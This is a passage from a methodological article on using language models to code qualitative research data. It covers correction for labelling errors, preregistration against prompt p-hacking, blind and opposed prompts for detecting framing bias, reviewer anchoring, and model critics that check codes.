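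If one text in ten is in the sample, a false positive in the sample gets the value 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9, so that each mistake counts for the ten texts it represents. The analyst then runs the regression on these values. Across 18 classification tasks, the method had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Fang and colleagues list free software for this and related methods. Some packages correct codes only when the codes are the outcome of an analysis. Those packages wouldn't help with two of the three economics papers, which used the codes to predict what players did.

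Correcting for errors in model labels reduces false positives but increases the risk of missing real effects. When Baumann and colleagues mixed human and model labels without correction, 30–38% of tests gave false positives when there was no real difference. Correction methods brought this down toward the intended 5%, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. Using only the human labels worked better on average. With 100 human labels, false positives fell to around 10%, and with 1,000 the overall error rate was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model.

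Card finds this puzzling because in theory adding a model's labels should help. Card also cites a study by Yang, Xu and colleagues in which the method became useful for most datasets only with 800 to 1,000 human labels. Weak models may be part of the reason. In the nurse example, the basic formula would give a wider margin than the human codes alone if the model disagreed with the human coders on more than about 22% of answers, equally often in each direction. More refined methods reduce this problem by giving less weight to a poor model.

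Human coding is also expensive. In the economics study, the assistants took 67 hours over five weeks and cost more than $1,000, while the models took 7.5 hours and cost $185. But human codes for just a tenth of the bargaining data would almost certainly have exposed the problem category, because its kappa was below 0.6 in 97% of the random tenths the team drew.

The correction treats the human codes as correct, so it can't remove a slant in the codebook the human coders used. It also doesn't apply to open themes, where people and models have no shared codes to compare.

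### Registering an analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet

In many fields, researchers guard against p-hacking by preregistering, which means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. This works poorly when a model does the coding, because the texts and the model are already available. An analyst can try twenty prompts in private and then register the one that gives the most favorable result.

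Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering a study for a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher develops the prompt on current models, then registers the prompt, settings, statistical test, rules for invalid output and a precise description of which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released afterwards counts.

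The researchers tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how many of 100 pairs of daily food diaries showed fewer calories on the second day, which should be about half. They ran 11 set-ups on 20 models from four companies. Some set-ups changed only technical settings, while others used loaded wording, such as describing a diet intervention as promising. A set-up counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or found fewer calories on the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

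Of the 23 successful hacks on the reviews, 17 (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 (73%) on the diaries. The team also followed its own procedure with seven set-ups whose hacks had succeeded on the last model released before registration, and six of them failed on the first model released afterwards. Analyses with the next model detected real differences that the team had built into the diary data about as often as repeat analyses with the same model did. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

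However, the diary threshold of 53% is low. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. About a quarter of all the printed diary results reached 53%, and 27% of those hacks worked again on the next model. So a set-up that had hacked one model was hardly more likely than any other to hack the next. Most of these hacks look like luck, which an analyst with five harmless prompts can exploit. Testing on a new model is useful because it removes that advantage.

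The reviews suggest that a loaded prompt's effect can last longer. Only 12% of all results for the reviews reached the threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over. In one set-up, the prompt described the method for detecting AI text as promising and told the model how to treat unclear cases. This set-up reached 3% on all five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but on no other company's model. This pattern supports Thomas and colleagues' recommendation to register models from several companies.

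An analyst could still register many prompts and report only the one that works, though some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every registration public. Waiting for a better model wouldn't replace registration, because four of the six models released after the team registered could still be hacked with at least one set-up. Registration also has a drawback, because if the new model misreads the nurses' shorthand, the analyst can't fix the prompt and still present the result as the registered one.

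Registration also does nothing about a slant that the analyst commits to in advance, such as the broad definition of UNFAIRNESS.

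## How do blind and opposed prompts test for framing effects?

Researchers who hire people to code texts often don't tell them the hypothesis or which group each text came from. For example, a coder who expects night nurses to distrust a rota app may read "I still ring the ward to check" as distrust from a night nurse but diligence from a day nurse. A coder who doesn't know which shift each nurse works may still have opinions about apps, but can't easily apply them to only one shift.

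The Austrian party-name experiment showed that a group label can influence human coders. According to Vallejo Vera and Driggers, the Greens' name raised the share of positive codes by 22 percentage points, of which 19 came from the neutral category and only three from the negative one.

Blinding is hard for small teams because the people who know the interviews best usually also thought of the hypothesis. An analyst can blind a model more easily, by opening a new session and leaving the hypothesis out of the prompt.

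### A procedure for one code

The analyst needs to choose the code to test in advance, preferably the one on which the study's conclusion depends. If the analyst tested twenty codes instead, about one would differ at the 5% level by chance.

1. Finish the codebook. Every prompt will contain the same definitions and examples.
2. Remove the hypothesis and any cue to the group, including headers such as "Nurse 14, resigned in June". Shuffle the answers so that their order gives nothing away.
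3. Run this blind prompt five times, each time in a new session.
4. Run two opposed prompts five times each. They add contrary expectations to the blind prompt.
5. Run a placebo prompt five times. It adds an expectation that has nothing to do with the code.
6. For each prompt, keep the code that each answer received in most of the five runs. Then compare the shifts between prompts with the differences between runs of the same prompt.

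For the rota study, the prompts could be as short as this:

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Blind | "Apply the codebook to this survey answer. Return 1 if DISTRUST applies and 0 if it does not." |
| Expects distrust | The same, plus "We expect most nurses to distrust the app." |
| Expects little distrust | The same, plus "We expect very few nurses to distrust the app." |
| Placebo | The same, plus "We expect most answers to be under thirty words long." |

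Both opposed prompts mention distrust, so mentioning it can't by itself explain a difference between their results. The placebo controls for the possibility that any added sentence might change some codes, as the harmless line about an expert political scientist did for Llama 3.1.

Removing cues takes more than deleting a header. For the party-name experiment, the researchers also removed gendered wording and references to neighbouring sentences. In a chat interface, a cue may come from an earlier conversation that the system remembers or from a filename such as "isolation_study_final".

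Here are invented results for 470 answers:

| Prompt | Answers with DISTRUST | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 141 (30.0%) | 137–145 |
| Placebo | 143 (30.4%) | 139–147 |
| Expects distrust | 169 (36.0%) | 164–173 |
| Expects little distrust | 134 (28.5%) | 130–139 |

The counts under the two opposed prompts differ by 35 answers, or about 7 percentage points. If 53 answers get the code only under the first prompt and 18 only under the second, McNemar's test gives 35² / 71 = 17.3, far more than chance would produce. The placebo count is well within the range of the blind runs, so the prompt's extra length isn't the cause.

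Stating in the prompt that distrust was expected raised the count by 28 answers, while stating that little was expected lowered it by only seven, which may be variation between runs. Perhaps the first expectation led the model to accept weaker evidence, but the second didn't make it ignore plain statements of distrust. If both prompts had raised the count, a more likely explanation would be that any mention of distrust makes the model look harder for it.

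The analyst would then report the blind coding as the main result and the opposed codings as a measure of how much a stated expectation can change the coding. Averaging the two opposed codings wouldn't necessarily give a neutral figure, because the two expectations may not shift the coding by the same amount.

### How many answers does the test need?

The number depends on the smallest shift worth detecting and on how many answers change code at all. For a paired comparison of two prompts, a good approximation is:

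n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of answers that change / (net shift)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. Suppose that 15% of the answers change code, as in the earlier example with 200 nurses, and that the analyst wants to detect a net shift of 5 points:

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470

With that many answers, about 47 would gain the code and 23 would lose it.

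Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers, or about 1,880. Fewer are needed if the prompt gives more consistent codes. If only 5% of the answers changed and all of those gained the code, about 160 answers would be enough. Random variation between reruns adds to the share of answers that change, which is a practical reason to use the majority code from several runs.

With only 200 answers, the test would miss a real shift of 5 points more than half the time. If such a team finds no significant difference, it has ruled out very large drift but not smaller drift that could change a modest conclusion. A team with 2,000 answers needs to run only a random 470 of them under every prompt.

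### Passages from the same interview

The formula assumes that the units are independent, but passages from one interview are not. If a nurse speaks ironically throughout, every passage may be hard to interpret, and an expectation could shift the codes for all of them in the same direction.

Suppose the 470 units are passages from 47 interviews, ten from each. Changing the prompt may affect the coding of passages from the same interview in similar ways, so statisticians divide the number of units by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passages per interview and ρ is the correlation between these effects within an interview. Even a low correlation of 0.1 gives 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 470 passages provide about as much information as 247 independent ones. The team would need roughly 890 passages from 89 interviews to reach the intended power. Taking more passages from the same 47 people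 would help much less.

The analysis has to allow for this as well, and the simplest way is to resample whole interviews:

1. Draw 47 interviews at random from the 47, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every passage from each interview drawn, with its codes under both prompts.
3. Calculate the difference between the prompts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

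If one nurse talked for twenty minutes about a refused request and supplied eight of the passages that gained the code, resampling single passages would treat these as eight separate pieces of evidence. When the analyst resamples whole interviews instead, that nurse is missing from more than a third of the draws, and the interval widens to reflect how much the result depends on one person. With only a dozen interviews, the interval will usually still be too narrow, and it makes more sense to report the shift for each interview.

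### Comparing lists of themes

Open theme extraction has no fixed code to count, so people have to compare the results. The team could run each opposed prompt twenty times on the same interviews and pair the resulting lists, one from each prompt, in random order. People who took no part in the study should rate the pairs.

The raters first match the themes in each pair of lists by their names and supporting quotes, without knowing what the prompts said. One list might contain "Nurses can keep family matters private" and the other "Nurses no longer confide in their managers", both based on the remark about not having to tell Maureen what the scan was for. This is a difference in interpretation, while a theme with no counterpart is a difference in selection. Some pairs should consist of two lists from the blind prompt, to show how many themes go unmatched when the same prompt is rerun.

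The raters see the two expectations only after that, and judge which one each list reflects. If the expectations had no effect, the raters would be right about half the time. With twenty pairs, the chance of getting at least 15 right by guessing is about 2%. If several raters judge the same twenty pairs, their judgements can't all be counted as independent. A clear result would also apply only to these interviews until somebody repeated the test with others.

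If the raters recognise the expectation, their matches show which part of the coding it affected. If it changed only the names of the themes, an analyst can reread the quotes and rename the themes, but if it changed which remarks the model selected, the analyst has to go back to the transcripts.

### Stability scores

An easier and better-tested check is to change the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter and see whether the codes stay the same. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) treat repeated runs of a prompt as if they were human coders and calculate Krippendorff's alpha among them. They do the same with versions of the prompt reworded by a separate paraphrasing program. They suggest an alpha of 0.8 as a rough guide to good stability, not a pass mark.

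The tests covered six datasets, including senators' tweets, party manifestos and open survey answers, and mostly used GPT-3.5. Each task had 30 runs of one prompt on up to 500 texts, then ten paraphrases at each of 25 settings, from close rewordings to garbled ones. Most tasks gave consistent results when the prompt stayed the same, and the consistency score usually settled after a few runs. Rewording the prompt reduced consistency more, and scores for the stance of tweets, the tone of news articles and the topics of survey answers fell below 0.8 or swung widely while the paraphrases were still fairly close to the original.

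Scores for the survey topics were low because the model often returned answers in the wrong format, and they rose sharply once Barrie and colleagues removed those answers. A low score is therefore a reason to check the raw output before rewriting the codebook. Barrie and colleagues put the cost of a scaled-down version of their checks at $3 to $150 with GPT-3.5, and even 2% of the texts showed the main trends for most datasets.

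However, the stability score can't detect a slant. Every faithful paraphrase of "We expect most nurses to distrust the app" contains the expectation, so a model that follows it consistently will score well. In the party-name experiment, the two Llama models gave almost identical codes in ten runs of the same prompt, with an alpha close to 1, but the party names still changed their codes. A stability score is useful alongside opposed prompts because it measures the noise to compare their effect against.

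### Reordered and reversed questions

Survey researchers have long known that people favour options near the top or bottom of a list and sometimes agree with a statement regardless of what it says. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) applied standard survey checks for these biases to three sizes of Llama 3.1. The models read 816 abstracts of biomedical papers and chose whether each paper's main contribution was a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. Li then changed which letter went with which option, reordered the options with their letters attached, or asked what was *not* the main contribution.

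Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed. The smallest model was the least stable, and the rarest category, interesting hypotheses, generally changed the most. Li set the models' randomness to zero, so random variation between runs should explain little of the changes.

The changes also affected Li's test of whether papers with technical advances attract fewer citations than papers with new findings. The smallest model's original labels showed no significant difference (p = 0.62), but one reordering of the options produced a significant one (p = 0.01). The middle-sized model's original labels showed a significant difference (p = 0.009), and reversing the question removed it (p = 0.69). Counting p < 0.1 as significant, the result changed between significant and not significant in five of the 15 comparisons.

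The reversed question is harder to interpret than the reordered one. Its options were pairs, such as "new finding or new theory", and a model that handles the negation badly may still have labelled the paper sensibly the first time. All three models are also from 2024. But reordering takes little extra work, and the German survey study did it for every answer.

For a single code, the analyst could ask the model whether a response expresses distrust and, in a separate session, whether it is free of distrust. A model that answers yes to both is following the wording of the question. This is close to an opposed test because each wording suggests a different answer, but neither tells the model what the analyst hopes to find.

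### What blinding leaves in place

A blind prompt contains the whole codebook, so a slanted definition such as the one for ISOLATION will raise the count under the blind, opposed and placebo prompts alike. To test a definition, the analyst has to get a second one from someone with a different view of the app and compare the two codings.

The codes may also reveal the hypothesis. A model that reads DISTRUST, ISOLATION, UNFAIRNESS and UNEXPLAINED DECISIONS can infer that the study is about the app's harms. Coding one category per request would hide the pattern, and plain labels such as REFUSED REQUEST would suggest less. Adding codes for benefits would also help, if the analyst wants to know about them. How much a model infers from a list of codes is unknown, and these remedies are untested.

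Sometimes the texts also reveal the group. "I've been on nights since March" identifies the shift, and deleting the sentence could remove the reason for the nurse's complaint. Telling the model to disregard the group may not help, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers found with party names.

Hiding context can also make the coding worse. The models in the bargaining study often misread the players' shorthand until a prompt explained it. In one of Barrie and colleagues' tasks, GPT-3.5 predicted from short profiles how Americans would vote. Its predictions became much less stable when the profiles left out party and ideology, though these were the best evidence of how someone would vote.

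The sensible compromise is to include facts in the prompt but leave out the team's expectations. The prompt may need to explain that "the board" means the old paper rota and that refusals arrive by text message, but it doesn't need to mention that the team thinks refusals damage trust. If a fact could either give context or reveal what the team expects, such as a nurse's resignation, the analyst can have the model code a sample with and without it in the prompt. A person who knows neither the hypothesis nor the prompt can then judge the answers that changed.

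### What researchers have tried, and what they may have to report

The procedure combines tested parts with proposals:

| Step | Trials with language models |
|---|---|
| Adding or removing group cues | Party names on political statements, and race and gender on life stories |
| Repeating and rewording the prompt | Barrie and colleagues, on twelve coding and prediction tasks |
| Reordering and reversing the question | Li, on one task |
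| Opposed expectations | AI agents analysing numbers, but not coding text |
| Placebo | An unknown investor's name in place of a famous one, but not an irrelevant expectation |
| Blinded comparison of themes | Raters who didn't know whether a person or a model wrote the codes, but not raters judging expectations |

The sample-size formula and the resampling are ordinary statistics and work the same way whether a person or a model did the coding. The least certain part is how much opposed expectations would affect a current model with a detailed codebook.

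Readers can't judge framing without knowing what the prompt said. Kempny, Frings and colleagues (2026), in *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, reviewed 75 studies published up to May 2025. Only 46 printed any of their prompts, 19 described them in general terms, and ten gave no details. In 49 of the studies, the researchers had refined their prompts over several rounds, so a printed prompt may be the last of several versions.

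The same team is working on COREQ+LLM, a reporting checklist that extends COREQ, a 2007 checklist for interview and focus-group studies. The only relevant item in COREQ covers which software the researchers used to manage the data. Fehring and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for the new checklist in *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*. A panel of experts rates each proposed item, and an item is included if more than 75% of them consider it desirable or essential. The panel has 141 members, according to the project's conference abstract, *COREQ+LLM*.

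According to the abstract, the checklist is meant to cover, among other things, prompting strategies and how researchers refined them, how they managed the research context across sessions, validation, and bias mitigation. Kempny and colleagues also want researchers to report complete prompts. If the final items follow these plans, a reader could see whether the prompt included the hypothesis, and perhaps see earlier drafts of the prompt. The published plans don't require a blind run or opposed prompts, and a reporting checklist normally covers what researchers did rather than requiring a particular test.

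The team had planned to publish the checklist in December 2025. In late November 2026, the journal's list of works citing the 2025 protocol included the review of 75 studies but no finished checklist. Another checklist, GUIDE-LLM, already has minimum requirements that include the exact prompts, any system-wide instructions and the number of runs. It also includes an item on whether the session kept anything from earlier exchanges, which matters for a blind run because the analyst may have already discussed the hypothesis with the model.

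## Can a second reader, human or model, catch a slanted coding?

Most teams that code with a language model have a person check its output. If the prompt has led the model to overuse DISTRUST, a colleague who reads the codes beside the nurses' answers may still miss it, because seeing the model's code might change how they read an answer.

### Experts with and without suggestions

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested this with four policy experts and GPT-4, using eight interviews of about an hour each with people who shape AI policy in India.

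First, the experts listed the topics in four of the interviews. Two worked without the model's help, found 14 and 21 topics, and settled on a joint list of 27. The other two had the model's list of 22 topics and the transcripts it had labelled. They found 14 and 12, and settled on 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and added few of their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that the model's list didn't cover at all. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly although it took up only about 6% of the material.

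Next, each expert assigned topics from the final list to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with the model's suggested topics visible and one without. Cohen's kappa between expert and model averaged 0.44 without the suggestions and 0.72 with them. (The paper prints these as 43.9% and 71.5%, but they aren't percentages of matching codes.) Agreement was higher with suggestions for all four experts, though for one it rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. Excluding one who was interrupted, the experts also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions.

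Choi and colleagues call this anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only four experts, with two interviews each. The suggestions may also have helped the experts notice topics that a tired reader would have missed, but the study had no independent reading to test this. Whether the experts' codes got better or worse, they were no longer an independent check on the model.

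### When the reviewed codes become the answer key

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger, preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main material was 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and the codebook had 20 labels. Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it. One group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

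Without suggestions, the majority of the five readers applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, the majority applied 81% to 87%, depending on the display. Telling readers that the labels came from AI didn't make them much more sceptical. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five applied rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them. A team could easily report this as a gain in reliability, although the readers agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestions.

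GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the study would have found. People working alone applied the label for basing vaccine decisions on data to four quotes, while people who saw GPT-4's labels as plain text applied it to 19. With that increase, an analyst would have called this motive as common as wanting to get back to normal, rather than rare.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against both sets of human labels. These are the average F1 scores:

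| Reference coding | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| People who saw that model's labels | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neither model's output had changed between the two rows. For one label, on community organisations' role in health education, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A team that makes its reference coding by correcting the model's draft will therefore tend to overstate the model's accuracy. The statistical corrections described earlier would also remove too little if the people who supply the human codes had seen the model's answers, because the model's errors would look smaller than they are.

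The crowdworkers had no special training and the task was deliberately ambiguous, so the majority answer among those who worked unaided isn't a firm standard either, and some of the suggestions the others accepted were probably right. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether people who know the community would resist the suggestions more. The smaller study suggests that expertise alone isn't enough protection.

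Neither experiment used suggestions from a loaded prompt. A reviewer might well reject the code DISTRUST for the nurse who swaps shifts on the bus, but a suggestion could easily sway the reviewer on the nurse who still rings the ward.

### How a team can end up confirming itself

A diligent reviewer can still check the wrong thing. In *DeTAILS*, Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace watched 18 qualitative researchers use a tool of the same name to analyse 30 Reddit posts each. Each participant supplied research questions and a few relevant papers. The tool, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, used these to suggest concepts for the participant to accept or drop. It then used the chosen concepts to code some of the posts and draft a codebook. After the participant edited the codebook, the tool applied it to the remaining posts and grouped the codes into themes.

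Participants changed little of the tool's output, though they were free to edit all of it. On a scale where 1 means they left the output unchanged, the suggested concepts averaged 0.86, the first round of codes had a median of 0.96, and the themes scored 1 for all 18 people. Participants did check the output, for instance by asking whether a quote fitted its code, but Sharma and colleagues found that participants questioned the model much more than they questioned their own assumptions. One participant said of the output, "this again verifies what I'm thinking and also builds upon it".

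Participants may have had little reason to overhaul the themes in a two-hour session with an unfamiliar tool, and one estimated that checking the results for a real study would take a week. The study also had no control group. But the participant who felt confirmed had supplied the questions and papers that the tool used to build its codes, so some of that agreement was to be expected.

In the rota study, this could happen as follows:

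1. The analyst suspects that the app isolates nurses and writes the prompt accordingly.
2. The model gives ISOLATION to 90 answers, with a plausible reason for each.
3. The analyst checks the codes and accepts most of them.
4. A colleague who knows what the analyst expects reviews them too, with the model's codes visible, and also accepts most.
5. The team reports that two people and a model agree, and uses the accepted codes as examples in the prompt for the next interviews.

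Everyone who has read the answers had already encountered the idea of isolation, even though the report now seems to rest on three readings. Checking each code against its quote doesn't help much if the analyst's definition of ISOLATION is as broad as the earlier one.

The loop is easiest to break before step 3. If the colleague codes 50 randomly chosen answers before seeing any of the model's output, the model can't have influenced those codes. Suppose the colleague codes nine of the 50 answers as isolation and the model codes 22. The team then has to explain a disagreement it might never have seen if the colleague had started from the model's codes. The team should keep the colleague's first codes unchanged, because revising them after seeing the model's would reintroduce the anchoring.

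This removes the model's influence on the reviewer but not the analyst's. A colleague who knows the hypothesis, or works from the slanted definition, may also find isolation in 22 answers. The instructions for the sample should therefore reveal no more than the blind prompt in the previous section. If the team suspects that the codebook is slanted, the colleague can code the sample without it.

### A critic for every positive code

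In adversarial recoding, the second reader instead tries to refute the first coding from the text. In 2026, researchers tested four related designs with models as the second readers. In all four, they measured how closely the codes matched human ones or whether a person judged them correct. None of the teams started from a deliberately slanted coding.

*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* has the simplest design. GPT-4o read 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed whether new projects had passed their probation. It applied six codes, one at a time, and gave a reason whenever it used one. For four of the codes, the same model then received the email, the code's definition and the first reason in a second request, and judged whether the code should stand.

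The critic looked for two kinds of error: emails that fell outside the definition, and emails in which the writer was debating whether a criterion should count rather than applying it to the project. The critic was supposed to reject a code only if no part of the first reason held up.

To test this, one of the researchers judged 60 emails per code that the first pass had marked. The counts below follow from the rates in the paper:

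| Code | Unsound codes in 60 | Unsound codes removed | Sound codes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural alignment | 16 | 12 | 3 of 44 |
| Mentor engagement | 32 | 27 | 7 of 28 |
| Policy compliance | 12 | 7 | 0 of 48 |
| Technical and market | 28 | 21 | 2 of 32 |
| Total | 88 | 67 | 12 of 152 |

The critic removed about three-quarters of the unsound codes and rejected only 8% of the sound ones, which is a good result for an older model. But for mentor engagement, it rejected a quarter of the sound codes. The prompt for that code included an instruction to be "particularly suspicious" of writers who merely mentioned being a mentor. That instruction may have caused some of the wrong rejections, but the code was also hard to apply, and the study didn't test the instruction separately.

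The researchers had identified the two kinds of error from these same 240 emails, so the table may overstate how well the critic works. The person judging the emails also read the model's reasons while judging, which the researchers acknowledge could have anchored that person's judgments. A later evaluation added 150 randomly chosen emails and still found large gains, with F1 for mentor engagement rising from 0.55 to 0.79.

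The model greatly overused some codes in these first codings, and the critic corrected much of that. This suggests that a critic might catch a slant that adds unsupported codes. But the critic judged each email by the same definition as the first pass, so it can't correct a slant in the definition.

The critic also checked only emails that already had the code, so it could lower a count but not raise it. Suppose the analyst hopes to show that nurses like the app, and the prompt leads the model to miss half the complaints. This critic can't restore any of them, and it may reject a few that the model did find. The researchers suggest auditing a sample of uncoded passages. If the model missed many, they suggest running the critic on the uncoded passages with the rule reversed, so that it adds the code if any part of the text supports it.

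### Peers and debating partners

A peer debriefer is a colleague who questions the analyst's reading, understands the study and has no stake in the result. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives that role to language models. A first model coded interviews and explained its choices. Three others then revised the codes, one focusing on theory, one staying close to the speaker's words and one looking for practical use. The researchers tested the method on 39 interviews with software professionals and ten with university teachers.

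The main measure was the share of the model's codes that resembled a human code. For GPT-5 on one research question, this share rose from 23.6% to 46.9% with the practical reviser. A second pass without any perspective reached 32.3%, so the perspective seems to have contributed to the rise. But the test for resemblance was lenient, because Lin and colleagues rescaled cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1 and accepted anything above 0.7, which is a raw similarity of 0.4. A reviser could also raise the share by rewording codes the way human coders would, without correcting any interpretation.

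The revisers could keep, rename, move, merge or split codes, but they couldn't reject one for lack of support. An unsupported ISOLATION code might get a better name but would stay in the analysis. The revisers' perspectives were also framings. One interviewee said that when someone finds a bug, "people start pointing fingers at each other". In the paper's example, the theoretical reviser might code this as an absence of psychological safety, and the practical one as a need for blame-free reviews. The reviser that keeps to the speaker's words might call it finger-pointing. This reviser looks the most useful against a slant, because its task is to bring the code back toward what the person said.

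In one case, all three revisers caught the researchers' influence. The first model had created a code that mixed an interviewee's remarks with the interviewer's questions, and the revisers separated them. When the two are mixed, an interviewer's wording can end up in the results as if a participant had said it.

In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o mini code the same texts separately and then debate their disagreements for up to three rounds. One disagreement was over whether "what about negative harmony" was a real question. When the copies resolved a disagreement, they wrote a rule for similar cases. Both then recoded all the texts with the discussions and rules in the prompt.

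The texts came from four fields, including court cases and interviews about music. For every code, kappa between the two copies was above 0.85. Their F1 scores averaged 0.68 and went as low as 0.31, so on at least one code the copies agreed closely and were mostly wrong. Accuracy tended to be higher where discussions were longer and involved less compromise. Kim and Mitchell think hard arguments clarify what a code covers, but the evidence is a correlation across 20 codes whose texts also differed in other ways.

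Discussing only the answers that coders disagree on is a poor way to find a slant. If both copies have read that the team expects distrust, both may code the phone call to the ward as DISTRUST and so never discuss it. If only one chooses that code and persuades the other, the resulting rule could lead them to apply DISTRUST to every similar answer.

### An adversary from another company

*TACT* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough of the four designs. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each read the whole dataset separately and propose codes with supporting quotes. In the full version, an adversary model from one of the other two companies then criticises each model's codes and can point out passages or codes the original coder missed. The criticised model accepts or rejects each point and gives a reason, and a log records the exchange. A program then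 checks that every quote appears word for word in the data.

Another model, with its own adversary, merges the three lists of codes. Before seeing this output, the researchers code a random sample of the data, normally 10% but at least 50 texts. They then compare their codes with the models' and approve a codebook. Three models apply it, again with adversaries, and the majority decides each code. As a final check, the researchers code a second sample without seeing the models' results.

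Choudhuri and colleagues tried this on 256 Stack Overflow threads about the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, which another team had coded by hand in 2023. They ran it with and without the extra components of the full version:

| | Without adversaries | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Match of draft codebook with the 2023 coding (F1) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Match of final coding with the 2023 coding (F1) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
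| Median agreement among the three models (alpha) | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Cost of running the models | $35 | $86 |

The three analysts' adversaries raised 133 criticisms, mostly about thin or miscounted evidence and about codes to merge or split. The models accepted 97 in full and 23 in part. The match with the 2023 coding barely improved, but agreement among the models rose a good deal. The adversaries may not account for all of that rise, because the full version also hid codes that another model rated unlikely, leaving the three coders fewer to choose from.

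Two of TACT's designers coded 50 threads without seeing the models' codes, and their agreement with the models rose from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.85. But both designers had approved the codebook after reviewing the models' proposals, so this result shows only that people and models applied it similarly. The earlier blind sample did test whether the models had overlooked anything, and it turned up no missing codes.

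The three analysts supplied 1,405 quotes, and the program traced all of them to their sources. This check is a strong defence against invented quotes, but it doesn't detect a genuine quote that fails to support its code, like the one in De Paoli's analysis. Choudhuri and colleagues leave it to the researchers to judge whether each quote fits its code.

Using models from three companies should help with errors specific to one of them, though perhaps less than it seems. The TACT paper cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent judges. Using different models also doesn't protect against a loaded prompt, since all three analysts receive the same one. The paper lists the adversary's inputs at that stage as the dataset and the analyst's codes, so an expectation stated only in the analyst's prompt might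 not influence it directly. But it would still see a list of codes headed by ISOLATION and DISTRUST. The criticised model also makes the final decision, and one that has adopted the expectation could reject a sound objection, although the log would let a researcher find the objection.

### How to judge a critic

To judge a critic, the team needs to know which codes it rejected, not just how many. Suppose a model given a loaded prompt assigns DISTRUST to 80 of 200 nurses' answers. A careful reader who knows neither the prompt nor the critic's decisions finds that 62 of those codes are sound and 18 aren't, and that the model missed eight other answers that express distrust. The correct count is therefore 70, and the first coding contains 26 errors.

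Here are invented results for three critics that see only the 80 coded answers. The first is told to check whether the words of each answer support its code, the second to find a reason to reject the code, and the third to do the same check as the first after reading that the team expects distrust.

| | Check support | Find a reason to reject | Check, knowing the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound codes removed (of 18) | 12 | 17 | 3 |
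| Sound codes rejected (of 62) | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Missed answers restored (of 8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors remaining (26 before) | 17 | 29 | 24 |
| Answers with DISTRUST (correct: 70) | 65 | 43 | 76 |

Someone who counted only the unsound codes removed would choose the second critic, even though it leaves the coding with more errors than it had at the start. The Apache researchers had a milder version of this problem. Their critic tended to report an error even when part of the first reason was valid, until they told it twice that one bad reason doesn't cancel a good one.

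The third critic rejects almost nothing, which a team could mistake for proof that the first coding was sound. The first critic is the best of the three, yet its count is five too low. Missed answers had offset some of the unsound codes in the original count, and the critique removed only the unsound codes. To correct the count, someone also has to read the 120 answers that were not given the code, or a random sample of them.

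A test for framing drift should also give the critic codings from opposed prompts. In the earlier example with 470 answers, the model coded 169 as DISTRUST under the first prompt and 134 under the second. A critic that rejected a fifth of all codes at random would leave about 135 and 107, shrinking the gap from 35 to 28 without distinguishing slanted codes from sound ones. A useful critic would mostly accept the DISTRUST code on the 116 answers that received it under both prompts and concentrate its rejections on the 53 that received it only under the first. Some of those 53 may well express distrust, so a blind reader still has to check the codes the critic rejects.
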